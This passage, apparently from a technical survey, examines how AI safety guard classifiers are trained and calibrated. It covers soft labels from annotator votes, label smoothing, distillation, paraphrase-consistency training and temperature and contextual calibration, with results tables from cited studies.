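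| Oracle | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

The distance in the last column is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the vote shares. With two verdicts, it is the gap between the harm score and the share of "harmful" votes. Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but barely brought its predictions closer to the votes. It made both very large errors and near-exact matches with the votes rarer.

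An ordinary safety benchmark would show a smaller effect than ChaosNLI, which contains only items on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed. If annotators were unanimous on four-fifths of a safety benchmark and 70% of them agreed on each of the other items, the oracle's ECE would be 0.06, still more than half of the 0.10 that Liu and colleagues treat as poor calibration.

Accounting for annotator disagreement is unlikely to make released guard models look less overconfident. Suppose a guard model gets 90 of 100 verdicts right by the majority label. If 95% of people agree with each of those 90 verdicts and 20% agree with each of the other ten, average agreement is 87.5%. A model with 98% confidence would then be overconfident by 8 percentage points against the majority labels and 10.5 points against the votes.

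Whether the objection to ECE holds also depends on what the score is used for. If a platform decides each case by a panel's majority vote, the majority label is the outcome to predict, so ECE against it is a sound measure. It is also sound if a policy has a right answer that the majority usually finds. In both cases, the operator needs a different probability from the one the oracle gives.

The proposed distance has its own weakness in that it can favor exaggerated scores when there are few votes. Suppose 80% of people would call a comment harmful, and the harm score is compared with a single random vote. The expected distance is 0.32 for an accurate score of 0.8, but only 0.20 for an exaggerated score of 1. With three votes, the exaggerated score still has the smaller expected distance, at 0.200 compared with 0.205. Squared distance, which the Brier score uses, doesn't have this problem.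 Baan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a reliable estimate of how people vote, which most datasets can't provide.

### Do real votes teach more than smoothing?

Some of the best-known evidence for training on annotators' votes comes from images. The CIFAR-10H dataset has about 51 votes for each of 10,000 small photographs. In 2019, Peterson and colleagues found that training image classifiers on these votes improved both robustness and calibration, according to Kohli's *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026).

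Singh and colleagues compared training on vote shares with training on majority labels on three datasets, including 1,103 CIFAR-10H images sampled to cover all levels of disagreement. They kept a pretrained model fixed and trained only a small network on its output. The table shows results with majority labels first, then with vote shares. KL divergence is how much the cross-entropy on the votes exceeds its minimum, so it is zero when the predictions match the votes exactly.

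| Dataset | Votes per item | Accuracy (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H images | 50 | 78.5 → 78.1 | 0.596 → 0.406 |
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8 → 55.3 | 0.367 → 0.319 |
| Politeness ratings | 6.7 | 52.0 → 52.0 | 0.430 → 0.361 |

The paper reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but these figures give reductions of 32%, 13% and 16%, which average about 20%. All three reductions were statistically significant, but the only significant change in accuracy was the gain on ChaosNLI.

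The classifiers also got better at recognising disputed items. Entropy is zero for a unanimous vote and highest for an even split. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the entropy of the predictions and the entropy of the votes rose from 0.13 to 0.28. But the experiments didn't include label smoothing, so some of the lower KL divergence could have come from softening the targets, even without using the annotators' votes.

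Kohli ran that missing comparison by fine-tuning DeBERTa, an 86-million-parameter language model, on 2,179 ChaosNLI items. The smoothing amounts in the table use the same definition as before, with three classes.

| Training target | ECE against majority (%) | KL divergence from votes | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 3.6 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing of 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.182 | 0.487 |
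| Smoothing of 0.2 | 7.7 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothing of 0.3 | 9.9 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothing of 0.5 | 20.1 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Shares of 100 votes | 9.8 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Smoothing of 0.2 achieved more than half of the reduction in KL divergence without extra annotation. But no amount of smoothing raised the entropy correlation by more than 0.002, as expected when every item is given the same uncertainty. Even after temperature scaling, the best smoothed model still had an entropy correlation of only 0.494, compared with 0.654 for the model trained on votes.

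On the most disputed third of the test items, smoothing of 0.5 did better than vote shares, with a KL divergence of 0.143 compared with 0.167. On the clearest third it did worse, with 0.265 compared with 0.121. Most safety data probably resemble the clear items more than the disputed ones, so vote shares would usually be the better choice.

The model trained on votes had nearly three times the ECE of the model trained on majority labels, although its probabilities were much closer to how annotators voted. The oracle's problem therefore affects real classifiers too. A developer who chose between these two models by ECE would pick the one trained on majority labels, even though it reflected disagreement less accurately.

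Kohli also trained on the votes of 80 annotators and measured against those of the other 20, which tests whether the model had learned only the habits of particular annotators. The entropy correlation was 0.577 with vote shares and 0.417 with the best smoothing, so the advantage of vote shares held for people whose votes the model had never seen. Both groups came from the same pool, though, and a different population could disagree about different items.

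### How many annotators are enough?

The number of annotators a developer needs depends on how the classifier will be used. Kohli trained models on random subsets of the votes and calculated what percentage of the improvement each subset achieved, compared with the improvement from using all the votes instead of majority labels. The table gives these percentages for ChaosNLI and for DICES-990, in which at least 58 people rated the safety of each of 990 items.

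| Annotators per item | ChaosNLI, KL divergence | ChaosNLI, entropy correlation | DICES, KL divergence | DICES, entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 | 51 | 90 | 62 |
| 5 | 85 | 62 | 93 | 69 |
| 10 | 91 | 74 | 96 | 83 |
| 20 | 94 | 89 | 97 | 90 |
| 50 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 93 |

About ten annotators are enough to get the probabilities roughly right on ChaosNLI, but recognising disputed items takes 20 to 50. Kohli explains that KL divergence depends mostly on the most popular answer's share of the votes, which can be estimated from a few votes, while entropy also depends on how the remaining votes are split among the other answers.

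That can't be the whole explanation, because the same gap appears on DICES, which has only two answers. Another cause may be that small panels miss mild disagreement. If 90% of people would call an item unsafe, three raters will be unanimous 73% of the time, and the entropy of their votes will then be zero. The true entropy is 0.47 on a scale where an even split scores 1. The average target is still 0.9, so the probabilities are less affected.

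DICES is the closest of these datasets to a guard model's task. The entropy correlation was 0.44 with majority labels, 0.65 with three votes per item, and 0.77 with all 58 votes. Kohli calls this result exploratory. Majority labels marked 83.5% of the items as unsafe, and the experiment had no smoothing control, so smoothing alone might have produced much of the improvement in KL divergence. The models were also small text encoders, whereas most guard models build on larger language models.

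The savings from small panels may also be somewhat overstated, because only the training labels came from the smaller panels. Kohli always used the full set of votes on separate validation items to decide when to stop training. A developer with only five votes per item for both training and validation could expect a smaller improvement.

A developer with few votes per example can also add a fraction of an imaginary vote to each answer. With half a vote added to each of two verdicts, three "harmful" votes out of three become 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875. A unanimous panel then produces a soft label, and the ideal logit gap is 1.9 instead of unlimited. On ChaosNLI, adding a third of a vote to each of the three answers reduced the KL divergence with ten annotators to 0.137, close to the 0.136 with 100. The entropy correlation improved less, to 0.617, compared with 0.640 with 100 annotators.

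### Hate speech with one to five annotators

Most moderation datasets have far fewer votes per item than ChaosNLI. *Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) trained RoBERTa on hate speech data with one to five annotators per item. On one of its two datasets, ECE fell from 10.6% with majority labels to 5.5% with cross-entropy on soft labels, and to 3.7% with a loss that measures the distance between two distributions.

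Softer targets offset the hate speech classifier's overconfidence, but training on vote shares raised ECE on ChaosNLI. The ChaosNLI classifier started with an ECE of only 3.6%, and its data contained much more disagreement, so predictions that matched the votes looked underconfident when scored against the majority label.

The soft labels also made it harder to choose cases for review. The table shows the percentage of test items from both datasets that the classifier could decide by itself at a required level of accuracy.

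| Required accuracy | Trained on majority labels | Trained on soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 87.6 | 88.0 |
| 90% | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| 95% | 48.4 | 32.4 |

At 95% accuracy, people would have to review 68% of the items instead of 52%. As with label smoothing in image classifiers, the damage was greatest among the most confident verdicts. An entropy correlation can't reveal this problem because it measures only whether a model is unsure where people disagree, and a model can also be wrong about messages that people find clear.

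The way Khurana and colleagues converted votes into targets may have contributed. They applied a softmax to the vote counts instead of using vote shares, so the target depends on the difference between the counts. Votes of one to none, two to one and three to two all become 0.73, while three to none becomes 0.95 and five to none becomes 0.99. The target therefore reflects how many people labeled a message as well as how much they disagreed, and a classifier can't infer the number of annotators from the text.

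The Crowd-Calibrator method keeps the classifier trained on majority labels and adds a separate estimate of how a crowd would label each message. For hate speech, it uses small models, each trained to imitate one annotator who had labelled more than 2,000 items in other datasets. These models vote on a new message. If their combined vote is far from the classifier's prediction, or if the classifier is unsure, the message goes to a person.

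On familiar data, using the crowd estimate worked about as well as using the classifier's confidence alone. Average accuracy over all possible sizes of review queue was 92.9% with the crowd estimate and 93.0% without it. On three unfamiliar datasets, the crowd estimate raised this average from 69.8% to 72.0%, from 77.0% to 79.1%, and from 57.0% to 72.6%. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers reported results for whichever group of annotators worked best on each dataset.

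### Perspective API and the share of readers

Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, brought the descriptive meaning of a score into wide use. It launched in 2017 and handled up to 500 million requests a day. Its home page, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, defined the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive a text as toxic.

Jigsaw also released training data suited to this definition. The Civil Comments dataset contains about 2 million reader comments, and TensorFlow's dataset catalogue describes each toxicity value as the fraction of annotators who called the comment toxic. Between three and ten people rated most comments, as VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reported. A model trained on the data might predict a 70% likelihood of toxicity for a comment that seven of ten raters called toxic.

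In practice, a score of 0.7 may not mean that annotators would find 70% of such tweets toxic. Vidgen and colleagues collected tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British general election and sampled 1,000 of them evenly across the range of Perspective scores. Among tweets scored around 0.7, only about 20% were toxic according to a majority of the five annotators.

Majority labels can't explain the gap. If 70% of readers had objected to each of these tweets, a majority of five would have called 84% of them toxic. If the tweets were equally objectionable, a figure of 20% means that about a third of readers objected to each. Each annotator also called the tweets toxic much less often than the scores implied.

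Jigsaw's calibration may explain more. Vidgen and colleagues report that Jigsaw rescaled the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, mainly so that a threshold of 0.8 would stay useful when the model changed. Hartmann and colleagues add that, according to Jigsaw's documentation, the reference data were half toxic and half non-toxic. If a probability of 0.7 is correct when half of all texts are toxic, the same evidence implies a probability of only about 0.2 when one text in ten is toxic. A score calibrated to an even split therefore can't be the share of readers who would object to a comment in ordinary traffic.

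Vidgen and colleagues fitted a new curve to 80% of their annotated tweets, which cut the Brier score on the rest from 0.25 to 0.06. Much of the improvement must have come from lowering the toxicity scores overall, because the sampled tweets averaged about 0.5, although no annotator had called more than 103 of the 1,000 toxic.

The raters' instructions also differed from the published definition. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. Even a perfect estimate of the raters' votes would therefore not have given the share of readers who found a comment toxic under the published definition.

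Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change, so a calibration curve could go out of date unnoticed. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will stay active until December 31, 2026, and that the company will not help users move directly to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. After the shutdown, researchers can still compare those scores with human votes, but they can't score new texts.

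## Which softened training targets have been tried on guard models?

Guard models mostly learn from hard labels, which other language models often supply. The model in *GLiGuard* (2026), for example, learns from human verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe" and from GPT-4.1's labels for the type of harm. A few developers have preserved some of the uncertainty about each text by training on vote shares, a third verdict, another guard model's probabilities, or a score shared across paraphrases.

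### Vote shares

*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) trained two small classifiers for Polish text on volunteers' votes. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts, with seven or eight ratings per text on average. Each classifier gives a separate score for each of five categories of harm, and the loss is the cross-entropy between each score and the share of the text's raters who chose that category.

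They report the root-mean-square difference between the scores and the vote shares instead of ECE. It was 0.122 for the best version on their main test set. A classifier that scored every text at zero would have had an error of at least 0.19, so the scores carry information about the votes. But like the Brier score, this measure doesn't isolate calibration. It also includes the noise from small panels, about 0.18 for a text on which opinion is evenly split.

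When Wróbel and colleagues tested the models' verdicts, they counted a text as harmful if at least 60% of annotators agreed it was, but flagged it if its score reached 0.5. A text that 55% of annotators find hateful should score 0.55, so it would be flagged and counted as a false alarm.

On real user prompts, about 78% of the smaller model's flags were correct, compared with 32% for another Polish guard model of the same size. The two models also differ in training data and policy, so the soft labels may have contributed nothing to this gap. Wróbel and colleagues leave a comparison of soft and hard labels to future work.

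*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses votes from three classifiers instead of from people. The system looks for attempts to lead a chatbot into a harmful reply over several turns. Before each reply, a small network computes a risk score from the chatbot's internal state. The network is trained with an ordinary cross-entropy loss. Its target is the share of the three classifiers (GPT-4o, MD-Judge and a HarmBench classifier) that flagged the reply, so it can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

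These shares may reflect how strict each classifier is more than how uncertain it is that the reply is harmful. Yan and colleagues varied the number of classifiers that had to flag a reply before it counted as harmful. Requiring two instead of one made the first harmful reply appear about 2.6 turns later, in conversations that average around five turns. Requiring all three delayed it by only another 0.4 turns. This pattern could arise if one strict classifier flags replies long before the other two do, in which case a target of 1/3 would mostly reflect that classifier's policy.

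Calibration matters here because the system adds up the log-odds of its risk scores over the conversation. A score of 0.9 contributes 2.2 and a score of 0.999 contributes 6.9, before the system subtracts a baseline. Yan and colleagues don't report ECE, and they didn't test hard labels in place of the vote shares. The "calibration" term in their loss is cross-entropy on simulated future turns, with hard labels of 1 for attacks and 0 for harmless conversations. This term could push scores towards the extremes that the vote shares were meant to avoid.

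### A third verdict for doubtful cases

Qwen3Guard can answer "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe". In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), this verdict covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the policy of the application. The developers had few examples of it, so they created the labels themselves:

1. They split the training data into two halves.
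2. On the first half, they trained two models, one with a larger share of safe examples and one with a larger share of unsafe ones.
3. Both models judged the second half, and any text on which they disagreed became "controversial".
4. They swapped the halves and repeated the process.

The report's text calls the model with more safe examples the strict one. This is probably a mistake, because doubling the safe examples made a model more permissive in the developers' preliminary experiment.

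The procedure selects texts with an intermediate probability of harm. Suppose a model trained on the original data would give a text a harm score of *p*. Doubling the safe examples halves the predicted odds of harm, so the permissive model labels the text unsafe only if *p* is above 2/3. Doubling the unsafe examples doubles the odds, so the strict model labels it unsafe if *p* is above 1/3. The two models therefore disagree when *p* is between 1/3 and 2/3. The actual limits depend on the ratios the developers chose using validation data.

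Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label originates as a coarse soft label, but the model is trained on it as a third class with ordinary cross-entropy. The loss on a text with this label is therefore lowest when the model assigns that class a probability of 1. Other texts keep their hard labels, and the loss sets no limit on the gaps between their logits.

Qwen3Guard's third verdict, "controversial", also makes the harm score ambiguous. Suppose the model gives 0.1% to "safe", 98% to "controversial" and 1.9% to "unsafe". The harm score is 0.999 if controversial texts count as unsafe and 0.019 if they count as safe. Dropping "controversial" and renormalising over the other two verdicts gives 0.95. Counting it as half harmful gives 0.51, which is closest to the target a soft label would have set. Any ECE for Qwen3Guard depends on which of these four scores the tester uses.

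The middle verdict is more useful for switching between policies. On ToxicChat, the 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 68.9 with controversial prompts counted as unsafe and 82.8 with them counted as safe. On the Aegis prompts, it scored 91.4 with them counted as unsafe and 76.0 with them counted as safe. The two benchmarks evidently label controversial prompts differently, so a fixed target of 0.5 would have matched neither. The extra verdict has not made the model especially well calibrated either. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the model's average ECE was well above that of LLaDA-Guard, which learned from hard labels.

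*DT-Guard* (2026) relabels every two-to-one vote as "borderline", whichever verdict won, so it loses the difference between 1/3 and 2/3 that SafeDream keeps. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) combines the verdicts of three guard models into a five-level label for requests and responses. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), the majority of annotators chose "needs caution" on 3,840 of the 29,048 human-labelled examples (about 13%), but the developers changed all of these to a hard "safe" label for training.

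### Probabilities from another guard model

In distillation, a small student model learns to reproduce the output of a larger teacher. If the teacher gives a prompt a harm score of 0.7, the student's target is 0.7. The usual loss is the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's.

The student therefore learns the teacher's overconfidence. Suppose one kind of prompt is harmful 80% of the time, but the teacher's logit gaps are three times too wide. The teacher gives these prompts a score of 0.985, and the student learns to do the same. Dividing the teacher's gaps by three before training would change the target to 0.8. *Hard Gate Knowledge Distillation* (2022), a study of language models in general, argues for calibrating the teacher first, because matching a calibrated teacher's probabilities also improves the student's calibration.

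The nearest thing to a test of soft against hard targets on a guard model comes from Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*. They distilled Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, into a text encoder with 435 million. The loss gives equal weight to the teacher's score and the label in the dataset. If *t* is the teacher's score and *c* is the label, it has the same minimum as cross-entropy on the target

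$$\frac{t + c}{2}.$$

Lee and colleagues varied the temperature that divides the teacher's logits. At a temperature of zero, the teacher's score becomes a hard label of 0 or 1. This setting gave the best area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores rank harmful texts above harmless ones, so they used it in all their other experiments. They did not measure calibration in this ablation, and a target that improves the ranking can still produce probabilities that are too extreme.

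Even the hard setting could produce soft targets. When the teacher's verdict disagrees with the dataset's label, the formula gives a target of exactly 0.5. This could have affected a fair number of examples. Lee and colleagues used the training portion of WildGuardMix, and in the audit by Liu and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 misclassified about 18% of that dataset's test prompts. Lee and colleagues also added synthetic examples, but they labelled those with the teacher's own verdicts, so the targets could not be softened in this way.

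The direction of the KL divergence matters when the student is too small to match its teacher. Suppose a calibrated teacher gives two equally common kinds of prompt scores of 0.99 and 0.50, and the student can't tell them apart. With the usual forward divergence, the student learns the average score, 0.745, which is also calibrated. With the reverse divergence, it learns the average log-odds, which gives a score of 0.91. The smallest model in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), with 0.6 billion parameters, learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher with a loss that includes both divergences. By this calculation, the reverse part of the loss could make a student overconfident even if its teacher was not.

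The softened target can also come from the guard model itself. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3Guard with an extra loss term, used only on harmless examples, that measured the reverse divergence from the original model's probabilities. The loss still included the hard label, but the extra term limits the label's effect. With two verdicts and equal weights on the two terms, training would raise an original confidence of 0.90 in "safe" to 0.96 and no further.

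At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, this model flagged 4.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 9.4% to 13.7% for three other fine-tuned versions. The model without fine-tuning flagged 0.4%, so the extra term limited the increase in wrongly flagged prompts caused by fine-tuning but did not prevent it.

### Only the teacher's verdict

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, pass on only the teacher's verdict. Llama Guard 3 assigned about 97,000 prompts to seven categories of harm or marked them safe, and several small models learned from these labels. A prompt that the teacher scored at 0.55 gets the same label as one it scored at 0.99.

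A student that closely fits a teacher's hard verdicts estimates how likely the teacher is to flag a prompt. If the teacher flags 90% of a certain kind of prompt but only 70% are harmful, the student will score those prompts at 0.9. The student can therefore inherit the teacher's errors even though hard verdicts leave out how confident the teacher was.

The recipe also distorts probabilities because most of the students train with extra weight on harmful examples, to compensate for rare categories. The weight is the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, capped at 12. For self-harm, with roughly 1,300 examples, it is about 8. This multiplies the odds by 8, so a prompt with a 10% chance of a self-harm label gets a score of 0.47. A temperature can't undo this, because it only rescales the logit gap, while the weight adds a constant to it. Subtracting ln 8, or about 2.1, from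 the gap would correct it.

In a test with the smallest network, removing the weights cut the share of harmful prompts caught from 48.7% to 26.0% and the false alarm rate on harmless prompts from 16.7% to 9.0%. Since every model used a fixed threshold of 0.5, a lower threshold might have had much the same effect as the weights without inflating the scores. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues didn't measure calibration.

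### One target for all paraphrases

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained guard models to give the same score to different wordings of a chatbot's response. A language model rewrites each response several times, then checks whether each version keeps the original meaning. The guard model scores the versions that pass, and the method turns these scores into one shared target. The loss, which needs no human labels, is the average absolute difference between the scores and the target.

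The target depends on how the scores are spread. The method converts each version's probability of being safe into log-odds and finds the quartiles, $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$. It then calculates

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}.$$

A clearly positive result means that a few wordings look much safer than the rest, so the method uses the 25th percentile of the safety scores as the target. A clearly negative result means that a few look much less safe, so the target is the 75th percentile. Otherwise, the target is about the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious.

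For example, suppose five versions of a response have harm scores of 0.40, 0.38, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.03. Two score much lower than the others, so the target is 0.38, while the average would be 0.25. Pinneri and Louizos also tried the average and the median as targets, but both made the models more likely to classify everything as safe and lowered their accuracy.

This target doesn't depend on whether the response is actually harmful. If the guard model assigns near-certain probability to the wrong label for every wording, so does the target. Still, Pinneri and Louizos report that the training improved calibration. The table gives ECE in percent on BeaverTails responses, with and without temperature scaling.

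| Guard model | Original | Original, rescaled | Paraphrase-trained | Paraphrase-trained, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 28.7 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 12.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 25.6 | 17.4 | 18.2 | 11.8 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 4.7 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 8.7 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 4.5 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.4 | 32.2 | 42.8 | 22.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.4 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 23.7 |

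Paraphrase training cut ECE by 35% and 29% for the two Llama Guard models, less than the "up to 40%" in the paper's summary. It raised ECE for the Granite models, despite the paper's claim that their calibration was maintained. Temperature scaling alone gave a lower ECE than paraphrase training alone for all six models, but it needs labelled data.

The fitted temperatures help explain the pattern. For both Llama Guard models, the temperature was 5 before paraphrase training and about 3 afterwards. For the larger Granite model, it fell from 0.96 to 0.57, and a temperature below 1 means that a model is underconfident. Paraphrase training therefore seems to lower confidence in general, much as label smoothing does, which helps overconfident models and harms the others.

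Combining both methods gave the lowest ECE for five of the six models. Some of this advantage may be artificial, because Pinneri and Louizos capped the temperature at 5 and four of the original models reached that cap. A higher temperature might have lowered those models' ECE further. A lower ECE would mean little for ShieldGemma, though, because its verdicts were right less than half the time and moving every confidence to 0.5 would reduce its ECE to about 2%.

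Paraphrase training can make a model's unsafe verdicts more consistent across paraphrases, which temperature scaling can't do because it never moves a score across 0.5. Before training, when the smaller Llama Guard labeled a response unsafe, it labeled at least one paraphrase safe 79% of the time. After training, that fell to 37%. But for responses labeled safe, five of the six models became more likely to label at least one paraphrase unsafe. For the smaller Llama Guard, that rate rose from 1.3% to 2.9%.

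Some of the paraphrases probably changed the meaning, which would justify different scores. In a test against human ratings, only 64% of the sentence pairs that the checking model accepted were close in meaning. Raising the confidence required for acceptance to 95% increased this to 83%, but the model then accepted only 15% of the pairs that were close in meaning.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained a current guard model on hard and softened versions of the same labels and then compared calibration. The closest work on calibration is by Pinneri and Louizos, but they derive their target from the model's own scores. Lee and colleagues compare soft and hard targets, but they evaluate only ranking, not calibration.

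The missing experiment would fine-tune one base model several times on the same texts, changing only the target:

| Training target | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Majority label | The usual method, as a baseline |
| Majority label with smoothing over the two verdicts | Whether a fixed amount of softening is enough |
| Share of annotators who said "harmful" | Whether real votes do better |
| The same shares, shuffled among texts with the same majority label | Whether it matters which texts people dispute |
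| A teacher's probabilities, with and without temperature scaling | Whether calibrating the teacher helps the student |

The shuffled shares are a control that softens the labels by the same total amount as the real votes but removes the link between the softening and the text. If both versions had the same calibration, the developer wouldn't need to pay for extra annotators.

Each version should then get its own temperature, fitted on the same held-out data, because softening is worthwhile only if it improves on rescaling. That may be difficult, since Na found that a single temperature reduced ResponseGuard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. The experiment should also measure the Brier score against the votes and the error rate among the most confident verdicts, because softened labels made those verdicts less reliable in some of the studies of images and hate speech.

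Suitable data are scarce. DICES-990 is too small both to fine-tune a large guard model and to measure its calibration precisely, and Civil Comments contains readers' comments rather than conversations with a chatbot. A developer could train on a new set of conversations with about five votes each and keep DICES-990 for testing.

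## Is it better to soften the labels or to rescale a finished model?

Rescaling a finished model takes much less work than softening its training labels, because it needs no retraining and often only a few hundred labelled texts. It also achieved most of the available improvement in the one study that directly compares the two approaches on abusive text.

### How temperature scaling works

In a guard model with two verdicts, temperature scaling divides the logit gap *g* by a positive number, the temperature *T*, so the new harm score is

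$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}.$$

A gap of 4 normally gives a harm score of 0.98. At a temperature of 2 the gap becomes 2, and the score falls to 0.88.

| Logit gap | Original harm score | Harm score at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |

The developer finds the temperature in four steps:

1. Set aside labelled texts that the model did not train on.
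2. Run the model on them once and record each logit gap.
3. Search for the temperature that gives the lowest average log loss on these texts.
4. Divide every later logit gap by that temperature.

The texts used to choose the temperature must be new to the model. If the model already classifies its training texts correctly, lowering the temperature always reduces the loss on them, so the search would make the model more confident instead of less.

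Setting the derivative of the log loss to zero shows what the search achieves. Let $m_i$ be the size of the gap for text *i*, $\hat{p}_i$ the confidence after scaling, and $r_i$ equal to 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. At the best temperature,

$$\sum_i m_i\,(\hat{p}_i - r_i) = 0.$$

The best temperature makes average confidence match accuracy, with each text weighted by the size of its gap. If every gap were 4 and 88% of the verdicts were right, the best temperature would be 2. When the gaps vary, the temperature is a compromise. An error at a gap of 30 has six times the weight of one at a gap of 5, so a few errors at very large gaps can raise the temperature enough to make ordinary verdicts underconfident.

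Dividing the gaps by a positive number doesn't change their signs or their order, so the verdicts and their ranking stay the same. With three or more classes, the verdicts still don't change, but their ranking by confidence can change somewhat.

### Correcting a lean towards one verdict

A temperature can't correct a classifier's bias towards one verdict. Suppose a guard model's gaps are all 2 too high. A prompt with a 27% chance of harm should have a gap of −1, but the model gives it a gap of 1 and a score of 0.73. A higher temperature can bring the score close to 0.5 but never below it.

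The usual remedy is a map with an offset, known as Platt scaling, which changes the gap to

$$g' = a\,g + b.$$

Here *a* multiplies the gap, as 1/*T* does, and an offset *b* of −2 removes the lean. If *a* is positive, the map keeps texts in the same order of harm score, but it can change verdicts and which of them are least confident. Before the correction, a gap of 3 gives a more confident verdict than a gap of −2. Afterwards the gaps are 1 and −4, so the first text is the better candidate for human review.

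A more flexible version, Dirichlet calibration, multiplies the logarithms of the class probabilities by a matrix and adds an offset for each class. With three classes the matrix has nine numbers and there are three offsets, 12 in all. With two verdicts it has six, but only three combinations of them affect the harm score *p*:

$$g' = a\ln p - c\ln(1-p) + b.$$

The number *a* mainly stretches or shrinks low harm scores, and *c* does the same for high ones. A developer could use this map to correct confident "safe" verdicts more strongly than confident "harmful" ones.

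All these maps need labelled data. Contextual calibration avoids this by running the model on an input with no content, such as a single space, and dividing each verdict's probability on a text by its probability on the blank. After renormalising, this is the same as subtracting the blank's logit gap from the text's, so the method is a pure offset and flags any text that scores higher than the blank.

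Contextual calibration rescales a model's scores so that a blank message scores 50%. That is reasonable when a blank gives no reason to prefer either answer, but a blank message to a guard model is harmless and should get a low harm score. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard gave a space a harm score of 0.5% and Llama Guard 2 gave it 1.1%. After contextual calibration, WildGuard flags any prompt that originally scored above 0.5%. The defensive Aegis model gave the space 70.6%, so the method makes that model flag fewer prompts.

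### Rescaling guard models

Liu and colleagues tried both methods on their nine guard models. They fitted each model's temperature on the 450 prompts of XSTest and applied it to every dataset, because most datasets had no separate data for fitting. The table gives average ECE in percent. The prompt averages leave out the two datasets with only harmful prompts.

| Guard model | Prompts, original | Prompts, temperature | Prompts, contextual | Responses, original | Responses, temperature | Responses, contextual |
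|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 19.7 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 20.7 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 19.7 | 19.7 | 15.2 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 15.5 | 15.3 | 15.7 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| WildGuard | 18.1 | 16.8 | 33.7 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
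| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

The borrowed temperature barely improved calibration on prompts. The whole improvement in the prompt averages came from XSTest, one of the five datasets. On the other four, the six models' average ECE was 19.6% before scaling and 19.7% after. Calibration on responses improved slightly for every model except MD-Judge, which was not overconfident before scaling.

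Contextual calibration lowered average ECE across the seven prompt datasets for every model except WildGuard, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for prompts. Much of that improvement comes from the datasets that contain only harmful prompts, where raising every harm score automatically lowers ECE. On the datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, it helped only the first Llama Guard and the defensive Aegis model. The difference is clearest for WildGuard, whose ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench prompts but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on the OpenAI moderation data, which are mostly harmless.

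When the models classified responses, contextual calibration raised ECE for seven of the nine. Liu and colleagues suggest that a blank input is a poor measure of a model's bias when the real input is a long exchange. The low harm scores that most models gave blank inputs may matter more. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank response to a blank prompt a harm score of 1.2%, so calibration labelled any response that scored above that "unsafe".

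They also tried batch calibration, which estimates the offset from the model's average output on unlabelled texts. This in effect assumes that the two verdicts should be about equally common. Only 13% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic, and batch calibration raised the permissive Aegis model's ECE on that dataset from 8.2% to 27.9%.

Temperature scaling worked much better in Hu's study, which fitted each temperature on a random half of the pooled benchmark items and tested it on the other half. The table gives averages over 20 such splits, with ECE in percent.

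| General model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
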